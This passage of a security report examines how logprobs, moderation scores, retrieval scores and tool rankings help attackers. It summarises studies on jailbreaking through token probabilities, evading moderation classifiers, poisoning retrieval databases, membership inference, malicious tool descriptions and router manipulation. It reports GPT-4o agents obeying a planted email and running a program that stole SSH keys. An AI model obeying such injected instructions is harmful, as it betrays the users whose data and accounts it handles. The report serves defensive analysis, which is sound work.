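OpenAI and Microsoft are also retiring the models. Microsoft's *model retirements*, a list for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, set November 11, 2025 as the retirement date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. OpenAI had planned to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in September 2024, but according to the title of a thread on its community forum, the model was still available in April 2025. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo among the models due to shut down late in 2026. GPT-4o may last a little longer, since a more recent thread on the same forum gives its shutdown date as January 14, 2027.

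The open models will outlast all of these, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them and read every logprob. In 2026, Park and colleagues reran the template-and-search attack on seven such models and found that its success rate on the same model can vary widely. The attack had succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-2-7B in the original study, but it succeeded on 2% under default settings in the rerun. When the researchers added an instruction to behave like a conscientious person and left the attack unchanged, the rate rose to 58%. The same instruction raised PAIR's success rate by 4 percentage points and did not raise AutoDAN's.

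None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so they provide little direct evidence about the strongest current models. An attacker can't run this form of random search on GPT-6 Astra because it doesn't return logprobs. Based on the Claude results, an attacker could instead try a suffix found on one of the smaller GPT-6 models that still return them. It's unknown whether this would work, and the Claude 3 Opus results are a reason to think it might not.

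### Steering the answer instead of the prompt

The attacks described so far use logprobs to find a better prompt. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) instead uses them to change the answer as the model produces it.

The researchers started from the idea that a model that refuses a harmful question may still have learned the answer, which then shows up in its token probabilities. They took 100 harmful questions with written answers and fed the answers to several models one token at a time. More than 85% of the time, the next token of the harmful answer was among the model's five most likely tokens. If a service returns those five tokens, the attacker receives most of the answer, mixed with other words.

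The difficulty is choosing the right token, which JULI does with a small neural network that the attacker trains on 100 examples of harmful questions and answers. The attacker sends the question along with the answer so far, and the service returns the most likely next tokens with their logprobs. The small network adjusts the logprobs, and the attacker's program picks a token from the adjusted list and adds it to the answer. The process then repeats, with one call to the service for every token.

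The network mostly leaves the model's choices unchanged. It makes large corrections at only a few points, usually the beginnings of sentences, where the model might otherwise go back to refusing. The network can't produce the harmful answers on its own. When Wang and colleagues ran it without the target model's probabilities, it produced gibberish.

The researchers graded answers from 0 to 5 on their own measure, which rewards detailed and usable harmful information. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain harmful questions scored 0.06, JULI scored 3.19, and the best rival attack, FLIP, which disguises the wording of the question, scored 1.38. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, JULI beat FLIP by only 1.74 to 1.33, and FLIP scored higher on an older measure of harmfulness. A stronger model seems to give JULI more to extract, although two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

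The researchers invented both the attack and the measure that favors it, which warrants some suspicion, so it matters that they checked the measure by grading 120 answers by hand. The new measure agreed with the human grades much better than the older one did, but its scores were still too high, averaging 1.88 compared with 1.48 for the human grades.

The most useful experiment for a provider varied how many logprobs the attacker could see. The researchers attacked Llama-3-8B using two sets of harmful questions, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and scored the results on their own scale from 0 to 5.

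| What the attacker has | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Logprobs of the top 5 tokens | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| Logprobs of the top 10 tokens | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Logprobs of the top 50 tokens | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Logprobs of all 128,000 or so tokens | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| All logprobs and some of the model's weights | 3.44 | 3.13 |

The attacker's scores fall as access shrinks, but not steadily. The attacker did better with five logprobs than with ten on both sets of questions. This is probably noise, since an attacker with ten could ignore the last five. Five runs on AdvBench that differed only in their random seed scored between 2.30 and 2.82, a wider range than the gap between five and ten logprobs on either set.

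Cutting the list of logprobs from the whole vocabulary to five tokens lowered the attack's score by 28% on AdvBench and 41% on MaliciousInstruct. Wang and colleagues understate this when they describe the overall decrease as not significant, but they are right that five logprobs were enough for a serious attack. A provider that trims the list from twenty to five shouldn't expect much protection.

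Better safety training reduced the leak more than shortening the list of logprobs did. The team also attacked a version of Llama-3-8B protected by circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. With the top five logprobs, JULI scored 0.75 on AdvBench against this version, compared with 2.21 against the ordinary one.

JULI needs logprobs, so its published form can't run on the Gemini 3.X models, for which Google stopped returning them.

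### Moderation scores

Suppose a moderation service flags any text that scores above 0.5. If a small change lowers a text's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the service still flags it, and only an attacker who sees the score can tell that the change helped. Separate scores for each category reveal more, because they show which kind of harm the classifier has detected and whether a change has lowered the score for that category.

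Hayase and colleagues used safety scores to attack text-moderation-007, a classifier that OpenAI offered free in early 2024 and that returned both a flag and a score for each category. Of their 574 harmful sentences, 34% escaped every flag without any attack. The researchers then used the scores to guide an automated search for a single string that they could add to any harmful sentence to keep it from being flagged. After 2,000 requests, they had a string that worked on 99.2% of the 554 sentences they hadn't used in the search. The scores were consistent enough to guide such a search. When the researchers submitted one text 1,000 times, its highest score averaged 0.02 and varied by only about 0.0004. Searches tailored to a single sentence also worked on Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, though at first less often than on OpenAI's.

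The experiment shows that an attacker with scores can get past a classifier, but it doesn't show how much the scores helped, because the researchers didn't repeat the search with flags alone. They also didn't test Google's safety ratings or the moderation scores that OpenAI began returning with answers in June 2026. An attacker who gets a request past a filter still has to get the model to comply. If the airline also checks its assistant's answers, the answer has to pass too, which is harder to arrange because the attacker doesn't write it.

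## What do retrieval scores give away?

A logprob describes the model's answer, while a retrieval score describes a passage that may be given to the model before it answers. The search step adds the passages it picks to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it answers. An attacker who gets their own passage picked can therefore influence the answer.

### How a search picks its passages

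The search software stores an embedding of every passage in the database, which it gets from a program called an embedding model. For each question, it ranks the passages by cosine similarity and gives the LLM only the *k* highest-scoring ones. This is top-*k* selection, and researchers often test values of *k* between 3 and 10. (Agents can choose tools in a similar way, by matching a request against descriptions of the tools.)

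Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the passenger's question has the vector (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors here have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Cancellation fees | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
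| Planted passage | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

If *k* is 2, the model reads the refund rules and the cancellation fees. The planted passage comes third, so it has no effect on the answer.

Many systems add a second stage, in which a model called a reranker reads the question and a passage together and gives the pair a new score. This is slower than comparing vectors, so systems rerank only the top passages from the first stage. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), reranking lowered the rate at which planted passages reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. A planted passage has to get through both stages before it can influence the model that writes the answer. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) criticizes tests that assume it does and report only what the model does with the passage.

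### What an attacker learns from 0.60

Suppose the author of the planted passage edits it and its vector becomes (0.2, 0.98). The score rises to 0.75, which is still too low. As with moderation scores, only an author who sees the score knows to keep the edit. If the next edit moves the vector to (0.38, 0.92), the score reaches 0.86 and the planted passage replaces the one about cancellation fees. The score of the second-place passage is also useful, because it shows the author that the planted passage must score above 0.80.

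However, a service that returns only the top two results would show scores of 0.96 and 0.80 but no score for the planted passage. The passage's author sees its 0.60 score only if the service returns more results than it passes to the model. This is possible with OpenAI's direct search, which can return up to 50 results, when a developer runs the search and forwards only the best few to the model.

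The attacker can also often calculate 0.60 without help from the service. They wrote the passage, they can guess what passengers ask, and anyone can download or rent many embedding models. They can't calculate 0.80, because it depends on the airline's documents. They may also not know which embedding model the airline uses, but a returned score could help them identify it. They could compute the similarity between a question and their own passage under several models, then see which result matches the returned score.

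Attackers can use retrieval scores for three purposes: getting a planted passage into the top results, learning whether a particular document is in the database, and mapping what the database covers. The first requires a way to add text, such as sending an email to someone whose assistant searches their inbox, while the other two require only asking questions.

### Planting a passage

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested planted text on 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers added one malicious passage. Passages without special preparation never reached the top five results.

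They then put a short string of tokens in front of the passage. To find the string, a program generated many random strings, calculated how similar each made the passage to the question, and made the tokens in the best strings more likely in the next batch. On seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens got the passage into the top five nearly every time. On two harder collections, strings of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time.

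This attack depends entirely on similarity scores, which the researchers computed themselves from embeddings they requested through the embedding model's ordinary API. None of the scores came from the system under attack. Producing a string for one question took up to 150,000 embeddings and cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's model.

The attackers could not see the similarity score they had to beat. On the MS MARCO collection, that score, set by the fifth-best legitimate passage, averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. An attacker who could see those scores would know which questions were easy targets.

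Knowing the embedding model mattered more. When Chang and colleagues built strings for OpenAI's embedding model and used them against a search that ran on it, 90% of the passages reached the top five. Strings built for seven other models succeeded 0% to 30% of the time against the same search. But against searches that used Alibaba's Qwen embedding models, strings built for any of the models succeeded 60% to 100% of the time.

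Other attacks avoid the problem by writing readable text instead of strings. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the search software nor the questions users will ask, and who can add only one document. A language model invents questions that users from novices to experts might ask, and works some of them into a false document. It then revises the document repeatedly. After each revision, a surrogate embedding model measures how well the document matches the questions, and a surrogate LLM shows whether the document would mislead a model.

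The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, covering biomedical papers, financial reports and recent events. The search used a different embedding model from the surrogate, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues report how often GPT-4o mini repeated the false claim after the search had returned the planted document, so the overall success rate is that rate multiplied by the rate at which the search returned the document.

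| Collection | Document reached the top five | Model then repeated the claim | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA (financial) | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe (events) | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

In these trials, the target was a single fact. When one document had to answer questions about everything in the original, it ranked in the top five only about 40% of the time on the biomedical and financial collections.

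*Confundo* (2026), by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, also uses surrogates, and its attacker can't send the target any questions. The researchers trained a small language model to write short false passages about chosen questions. They rewarded the model when three surrogate embedding models rated a passage as relevant and a surrogate LLM repeated the false claim. Chunking can split a planted passage in half, so they also split passages at random during training and rewarded those that still worked. They also rewarded passages that still worked when the questions were reworded.

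On questions about the Harry Potter books, this attack made a system running Llama-3-8B give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the next best attack. With a reranker, the rate was 78%. The search in this test used one of the three embedding models from the training, so this result doesn't show that the attack works against an unfamiliar search. Another test provides better evidence, because the passages by Hu and colleagues ranked among the top results almost every time in three searches that weren't part of the training, including one based only on keywords.

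Surrogates did worse in Hayase and colleagues' experiments on LLMs, where a prompt optimized on one model never got a closely related model to produce the target sentence exactly. Retrieval is an easier target, probably because all embedding models are trained to place a question near text that answers it. A readable passage about refunds should score well for a refund question under most of them, while a string of odd tokens may work only because of a quirk in one model.

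An attacker needs some idea of the question, though perhaps not much. In November 2026, Sung, Zhou and colleagues published *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, which varies how many words of the question the attacker knows. They planted five passages per question and checked whether any reached the top ten. The clearest results come from 162 long scientific queries, which averaged about eleven usable words each. When the planted passages contained two randomly chosen words from the query, at least one passage reached the top ten for 39.5% of these queries. Four words raised this to 89.5%. With the full query, the attack succeeded on all 300 queries in the larger set from which the long ones came.

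Sung and colleagues ran the partial-word tests on a combination of keyword search and an older vector method, so the percentages may not hold for modern embeddings. They also didn't test what a model would do with the passages. But their attacker used no scores, and four words were usually enough.

### Is a document in the database?

Someone who wants to know whether a clinic's database contains a certain patient's letter could paste the letter into the search box and look at the best score. If the database stores the letter as a single passage and the software handles questions and passages identically, the two texts have the same vector and the score is 1.00. A best score of 0.70 would suggest that the letter isn't there. Chunking and reranking make the result less clear-cut. If the service returns the passage's text along with the score, the person can check the text directly instead of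 inferring a match from the score.

Membership inference means working out whether a database contains a given document. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game. A coin toss decides whether a document comes from inside or outside the database. The attacker sees the document, chooses a question, receives the system's answer and guesses whether the document came from the database. The database is private if no attacker can do noticeably better than chance. The attacker in this game sees an answer but no retrieval scores, and the main experiments have the same limitation.

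In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) built databases of 8,000 medical questions and 8,000 emails, and kept another 2,000 of each out. They then simply asked the model whether a text appeared in its context, including the text in the prompt. This made the search fetch the matching document and let the model compare the two. The search found the right document more than 95% of the time.

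Their black-box attacker saw only the model's "yes" or "no". Their gray-box attacker also saw the logprob of that word and could train a classifier on documents known to be in or out of the database. Neither attacker saw a retrieval score. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random document from the database above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The average AUC across three models and both databases was 0.80 for the black-box attack and 0.90 for the gray-box attack.

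Individual results differed widely from the average. On the medical texts, a model called Flan-UL2 answered "yes" for every text in the database but also for 61% of those outside it. With the logprobs and training, the attacker could identify 85% of the stored texts without wrongly flagging any others. For the other two models, the gray-box attacker's advantage was smaller.

The most worrying result for a provider came after Anderson and colleagues added a defense. They instructed Llama-3-8B not to reveal what was in its context, and put both the instruction and the retrieved emails in the part of the prompt reserved for system instructions. The black-box attack's AUC on the emails fell from 0.79 to 0.51, no better than guessing, but the gray-box AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The logprobs still gave the documents away after the model's answers had stopped doing so. The gray-box attacker also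 had training examples, though, so its success wasn't due to the logprobs alone.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Is Believing*, come closer to isolating the value of an auxiliary output. They split each document in two and sent the first part as a question. If the database contained the document, the answer should resemble the second part, and the model should be more certain of its words. One version of the attack had an AUC of 0.892 with both clues and 0.751 without the measure of certainty, which comes from token probabilities rather than retrieval scores.

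### Mapping what the database covers

An attacker with no particular document in mind can ask about many subjects and note which questions get a high top score. If questions about staff discipline score as high as questions about baggage, the airline's database probably contains personnel files, even if the assistant refuses to discuss them.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes what the search retrieves from what the model repeats in its answers. An attacker's questions can retrieve much of a database even if the answers reveal little of it, or retrieve only a small part that the model then copies out. Retrieval scores expose the search directly, so they can help an attacker map the database even when the model reveals little of its documents.

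Exact scores can reveal more than the subject. Return to the two-dimensional example, and suppose the attacker doesn't know that the refund rules have the vector (0.6, 0.8). Call it (*a*, *b*). The question (0.8, 0.6) gives a score of 0.96, and a second question with the vector (1, 0) gives 0.60:

0.8*a* + 0.6*b* = 0.96

*a* = 0.60

So *b* is 0.80, and two scores have revealed the whole vector. Tramèr and colleagues used the same method to copy simple classifiers. An embedding with 768 dimensions would take 768 suitable questions, and the attacker would need to know the embedding model and get precise, unmodified scores for the same passage each time. The attacker still wouldn't have the text, but could use the vector to test any number of guesses about it without sending the service another question.

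Services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity show which websites an answer relied on so that users can check it. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that even a plain list of sources shows attackers where to publish false information. Their attack collects documents from the sources a service names, keeping only those from sites where anyone can post. A language model reduces each document to simple statements, reverses them, mixes up the names and writes a new document from the result. The attacker then publishes it on the same site.

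In offline tests, the researchers added poisoned copies of some documents to a collection. Accuracy fell by nearly 21% in the worst case and by between 2% and 5% in most others. They also ran small live tests. First they invented people, published profiles of them, and confirmed that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered five questions about each person correctly. After they published contradictory profiles, accuracy fell from 100% to 5% for ChatGPT and to 35% for Perplexity. For questions about rare species, it fell from 100% to 85% for both.

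The results for invented people are dramatic because the researchers had written the original profiles too, so the false profiles had hardly any competition. The results for rare species are a better guide to what an attacker could do to an obscure but real subject. Neither test shows how much the list of sources helped, because Choi and colleagues didn't compare their attacker with one who had to guess the sources, and many people would guess Wikipedia and LinkedIn.

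### Once the model reads the passage

Retrieval can expose a model to prompt injection because a retrieved passage can contain instructions. Chang and colleagues tested this with the emails of an Enron employee. They wrote ten questions the employee might ask about their mail, and for each question they planted one email with instructions to run a program that copied the user's SSH keys. These files let someone log in to other computers. In a system where several GPT-4o agents divided the work, the most successful version of the email got the program to run in 80% of trials.

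When one GPT-4o agent did everything, the same kind of email succeeded at most 4% of the time. The researchers suspect that in the team, the agent that ran the code received only a request from a trusted colleague, not the email itself. The success of an attack therefore depends both on getting a passage into the context and on how the developer has built the rest of the system.

A passage can also weaken refusals even if it contains no instructions or harmful content. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) sent 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. When including documents, they used a keyword search to pick the five most relevant paragraphs and instructed the model to answer using only those. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. With documents, the share of unsafe answers rose sharply for eight of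 the 11 models. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Two models checked the paragraphs and, for 94.7% of the questions, found nothing unsafe in any of the five. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
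| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers based on harmless documents and found two patterns. In some answers, the model turned innocent information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its training. An and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but not to refuse them when the task looks like summarizing sources.

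If that explanation is right, the instruction to answer from documents may be causing some of the unsafe answers. The prompts with and without documents had different instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the documents. The documents do seem to contribute, because adding more of them generally produced more unsafe answers. All 11 models are now old, and the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that the problem was already much smaller in some models than in others.

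A well-stocked database might therefore help a jailbreaker even if they can't add anything to it. They could use retrieval scores to find wordings that bring in closely related passages. An and colleagues didn't test whether more relevant passages weaken refusals more, but they found that jailbreaks developed without retrieval often failed once documents were present. Optimizing a jailbreak for a particular set of documents helped, but changing the prompt can change which documents the search returns.

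### How much does the exposed score add?

None of these studies runs the same attack with and without the target's retrieval score. Few researchers seem to have studied attackers who can see the score but not the embedding model's weights. Chen and colleagues list what 12 earlier poisoning attacks require. Seven need the weights, four use neither the weights nor outputs from the search, and only one, GARAG, relies on search outputs without needing the weights.

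*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) comes close to measuring how much ranking feedback helps an attacker. It tests attacks that alter the user's question in systems whose documents form a network of linked facts. An attacker who saw only how the search ranked its results did more damage than most rival attacks, and one who could also use the embedding model's gradients did more still in all 18 settings. But the study doesn't compare the ranking-based attack with the same attack without feedback. A ranking also gives an attacker less information than a score. *DeRAG* (2025) describes using a chosen passage's rank to search for changes to a question that bring the passage into the top *k*. In the airline example, an edit that raised the planted passage's score from 0.60 to 0.75 would still leave it ranked third.

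Chen and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much score feedback helps attackers. On the biomedical collection, their false document reached the top five 65.6% of the time without the revision process guided by the surrogate's similarity scores, and 74.2% with it. The gain is useful, but most of the success came from writing a relevant document to begin with. The comparison also can't show whether the target's own scores would have helped more than the surrogate's.

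Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit varies a lot. Their simplest alternative to the optimized string was to copy the user's question into the planted email. In the experiment with the team of GPT-4o agents, this put the email in the top five every time. In another experiment, where the email was designed to spread to the user's contacts, copying the question worked for only 56% of searches by GPT-4o, while the optimized string worked for all.

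An attacker who wants to plant a passage probably gains little from the target's score if they can guess the question and know the embedding model, because they can calculate the score themselves. The score could help much more if it lets them identify an unknown embedding model, because strings built for other models did badly against OpenAI's. Attackers who write readable text need the score less in either case.

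Membership inference and mapping are different, because a surrogate can imitate the airline's search software but can't show which documents the airline has uploaded. An attacker has to get that information from the airline's own system, and a precise score for a well-chosen question may provide it more directly than the model's answer does. The lack of experiments matters more here than for planted passages, because a developer who prints "87% match" beside an answer has little evidence about how much an attacker can learn from that number.

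## What do an agent's rankings and traces give away?

Suppose the passenger gives up on the airline's assistant and asks a personal agent to get the refund. The agent can use a catalog of tools from outside developers, including several that handle flight refunds. It picks one mainly by reading the names and descriptions that the developers wrote. The developer of a malicious tool is therefore in much the same position as the author of a planted passage, but has more to gain, because the chosen tool receives the passenger's booking details and runs its developer's code.

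Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) lists open catalogs, including the official MCP Registry, where anyone with a free GitHub account or a cheap web domain can publish a tool and nobody reviews new entries by default.

### From a request to an action

Thousands of tool descriptions won't fit in a model's context, so a search step shortlists the few closest to the request, as it does with passages. The model reads the shortlist and writes the name of one tool and its arguments, such as a booking number. The tool runs and sends back a message, but the agent can't see what else the tool did. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) point out in *Spoofing the Toolbox* that a malicious tool can do the job properly and cause harm at the same time.

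Some systems also have a router, which decides which model should handle the request, and a planner, which drafts several plans and scores them. Most of these steps involve a number that a service could return.

| Step | Number | What an attacker could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A router picks a model | Score for how hard the request looks | How close the request is to the cutoff for another model |
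| A search shortlists tools | Similarity score and rank | Whether a tool's description reached the model |
| A planner compares plans | Score for each plan | Which plan nearly won |
| The model names a tool | Probability of each token in the name | How close a tool came to winning |
| The model fills in arguments | Probability of each token | How sure the model is of the details it sends |

Commercial services rarely seem to return a full ranking of an agent's possible actions. The earlier table lists no such ranking among OpenAI's and Google's outputs. The agent history that OpenAI returns shows which tool the agent called, but not how close the other tools came to being chosen. Developers can still create their own rankings by logging every similarity score if they run their own search step, or by calculating the probability of every tool name if they run an open model.

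Logprobs for the tool name would reveal part of a ranking, but they can be misleading. If RefundDesk and RefundNow both start with the token "Refund", the first token's logprob doesn't show which tool is more likely. A reasoning model has usually chosen a tool before it writes the name, so the name can have a probability near 1 even if the choice was close when the reasoning began.

### From "not chosen" to "second, and close"

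Suppose the shortlist contains RefundDesk, ClaimBack and a malicious tool called FareHelper. FareHelper's author tries four versions of its description, and the agent always picks the tool to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Version | RefundDesk | ClaimBack | FareHelper | Result for FareHelper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | Not chosen |
| 2 | 55% | 15% | 30% | Not chosen |
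| 3 | 46% | 10% | 44% | Not chosen |
| 4 | 40% | 8% | 52% | Chosen |

An author who sees only the agent's choice sees FareHelper lose three times and might give up on version 3, which almost works. With the probabilities, the author also sees FareHelper move from third place to second, then to two points behind the leader.

Withholding the probabilities doesn't keep them secret if the agent picks tools at random in proportion to them. The author can repeat the request and count how often FareHelper wins. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is

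√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a rate of 30% and 100 runs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the author would usually measure something between 21% and 39%. That is easily enough precision to tell version 2 from version 1, and just about enough to tell version 2 from version 3. Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect. To tell 30% from 32% with similar confidence, the author would need about 4,300 runs of each version. If the service published the probabilities, one run of each would show the difference.

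If the agent always picks the most likely tool, the author may learn nothing new by repeating the same request, but can reword it instead. A tool that narrowly loses on one wording will probably win on some others, and the author can use the share of wordings it wins as a score, much as Ilyas and colleagues got a score by counting labels.

The author can run these tests on their own account, though without a company's private tools or its instructions to the agent.

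### Improving a tool by counting its wins

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses how often an agent chooses a tool. The attacker is a tool provider who can read the descriptions of rival tools and receives usage statistics from the platform, along with a sample of users' requests. In each of ten rounds, a language model rewrites the tool's name and description, the agent handles the requests, and the model receives the share of requests for which the agent chose the tool, to use in the next rewrite.

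The researchers gave agents five real tools for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, so an agent choosing at random would pick a given tool about 20% of the time. They compared their attack with adding a fixed sales pitch to the tool's description, which requires no feedback. They also tested a defense in which the agent's own model rewrites every description in neutral language before choosing. The table shows how often agents chose the attacker's tool.

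| Agent's model | No attack | ToolTweak | Sales pitch | ToolTweak, with defense | Sales pitch, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
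| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |

The sales pitch did better than the attack that used feedback on five of the six models. ToolTweak's figures are also slightly inflated, because they use each tool's best round out of ten and some of those rounds were probably lucky.

With the defense in place, ToolTweak did better than the pitch on every model. The feedback may explain this, but the researchers had also told the writing model to keep its descriptions realistic enough to get past defenses. Better evidence that the feedback helps comes from a test in which the attacker repeated the whole process against agents already using the defense. The tool's share rose on all six models. On DeepSeek, for example, it rose from 48.6% to 59.7%.

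Sneh and colleagues' attack still reached a selection rate of around 60% without the users' requests or the rival descriptions, compared with around 80% with both.

### Attacks that never contact the target

The attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* gets no statistics and can't send the target any requests. Dai and colleagues developed their tool descriptions on a surrogate agent running Llama-3.3-70B, and the only feedback was which tool it chose. They sorted its choices into four outcomes: the malicious tool, the genuine tool it imitates, some other tool, or none.

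These outcomes are more useful to an attacker than a plain "not chosen". If the agent picks some other tool, the description has moved away from the genuine one without becoming attractive enough, so the attack blends that description with an earlier version that worked. If the agent picks nothing, the description has probably drifted too far from the task.

The attacker's language model also received a measure of how natural each description sounded. With only this feedback, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers then showed the model examples of earlier successes and failures and adjusted how heavily it rewrote each description. In the full version of the attack, the surrogate chose the malicious tool from among ten about 88% of the time. Most of the improvement came from using the same replies better, without any ranking or probability.

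The descriptions also worked on four models that weren't used to develop them, with success rates ranging from 74% to 92.13%, the highest on GPT-5. If a description transfers this well, the target's feedback can't add much. This fits the results for planted passages, where readable text also transferred better than strings of odd tokens.

Other descriptions transferred less reliably. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, introduced ToolHijacker, which uses a surrogate search step as well as a surrogate model. In their tests, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.43% of requests with a catalog of 199 genuine tools and 85.14% with 9,650. But when Dai and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on their own collection of tools, its success rate was 75% on the surrogate model and only 43% on Qwen2.5-Coder. An attacker who could see Qwen2.5-Coder's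 choices would at least have noticed the lower success rate.

ToolHijacker also shows why the step that produces a ranking matters. Each malicious description has one part designed to get it through the search and another to get the model to choose it. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task, using GPT-4o and descriptions written by a language model.

| Description | Reached the shortlist | Chosen by the model |
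|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Search part only | 100% | 5% |
| Persuasion part only | 65% | 63% |

An attacker who could see only the retrieval rank would think the search part was a complete success, although the model almost never chose the tool. The persuasion part was chosen nearly every time it reached the model, so the attacker would need to fix the search, not the wording. But an attacker who sees only "not chosen" can't tell whether the search or the persuasion failed. A list of the shortlisted tools, even without scores, would show which one failed.

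### Filling the shortlist

If an attacker publishes many tools and they take every place on the shortlist, the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model, because any tool it picks will belong to the attacker.

Jawad and Brunel did this without access to the target's search results or its genuine tools. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate tool names and descriptions for a set of expected requests. Using a surrogate embedding model to measure closeness, a program then repeatedly picked the candidate that was close to the most requests, until every request had enough malicious tools near it.

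In a catalog of 11,759 tools, the attack needed an average of 145 malicious ones per task, or about 1.2% of the catalog. They filled all five places on the shortlist for 91% of new requests about the same task. Depending on the model, the agent chose a malicious tool for 94.6% to 96.1% of requests. The surrogate and the target used the same embedding model in this test. When they used different ones, the attack filled the shortlist for 69% to 87% of requests across three target embedding models, with only 30 malicious tools.

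Knowing the length of the shortlist helps the attacker. In another test, a set of tools designed to fill five places did so 82% of the time, but the same set filled a ten-place shortlist only 52% of the time. An agent that displays its shortlist reveals its length, although an attacker who doesn't know the length can publish more tools to allow for a longer list. A set of 311 tools filled all ten places 82% of the time.

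Limiting each publisher to two places on the shortlist worked better than the other defenses in the study. When a single account published 100 malicious tools, the limit cut the share of requests in which the agent chose a malicious tool from 84.8% to 41.4%. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

### Router confidence

Many routers send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The router gives a request *x* a score S(x), and the developer sets a cutoff τ:

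- if S(x) < τ, the weak model answers;
- otherwise, the strong model answers.

An attacker might steer requests to a more expensive model to run up the developer's bill or to get expensive answers at a cheap price. Steering a request to a cheaper model can be a safety problem. *RerouteGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a short phrase asking for a fast reply sends a harmful request to a cheaper, less secure model, which answers it.

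In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) looked for short token strings that would send any request to the strong model. Their search works like the random search for jailbreak suffixes, with the router's score in place of a logprob. They call the attack white-box because their attacker knows the router's design and parameters. But the search uses only the scores, so anyone who could get the router's score for any text they chose could run it.

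They also ran the search on one router and used the resulting strings on another. The search method is the same in both versions, so comparing them shows how much the target's own scores help. The table covers multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each figure is the share of questions originally sent to the weak model that the strings moved to the strong model.

| Type of target router | Strings found with the target's own scores | Strings found with another router's scores |
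|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past questions | 90% | 53% to 82% |
| Matrix factorization | 78% | 16% to 66% |
| Small text classifier | 100% | 44% to 56% |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 95% | 74% to 81% |

The target's own scores helped in every case, and helped substantially for two of the routers. But they weren't essential, because strings from the best surrogate still moved more than half of the questions for every target.

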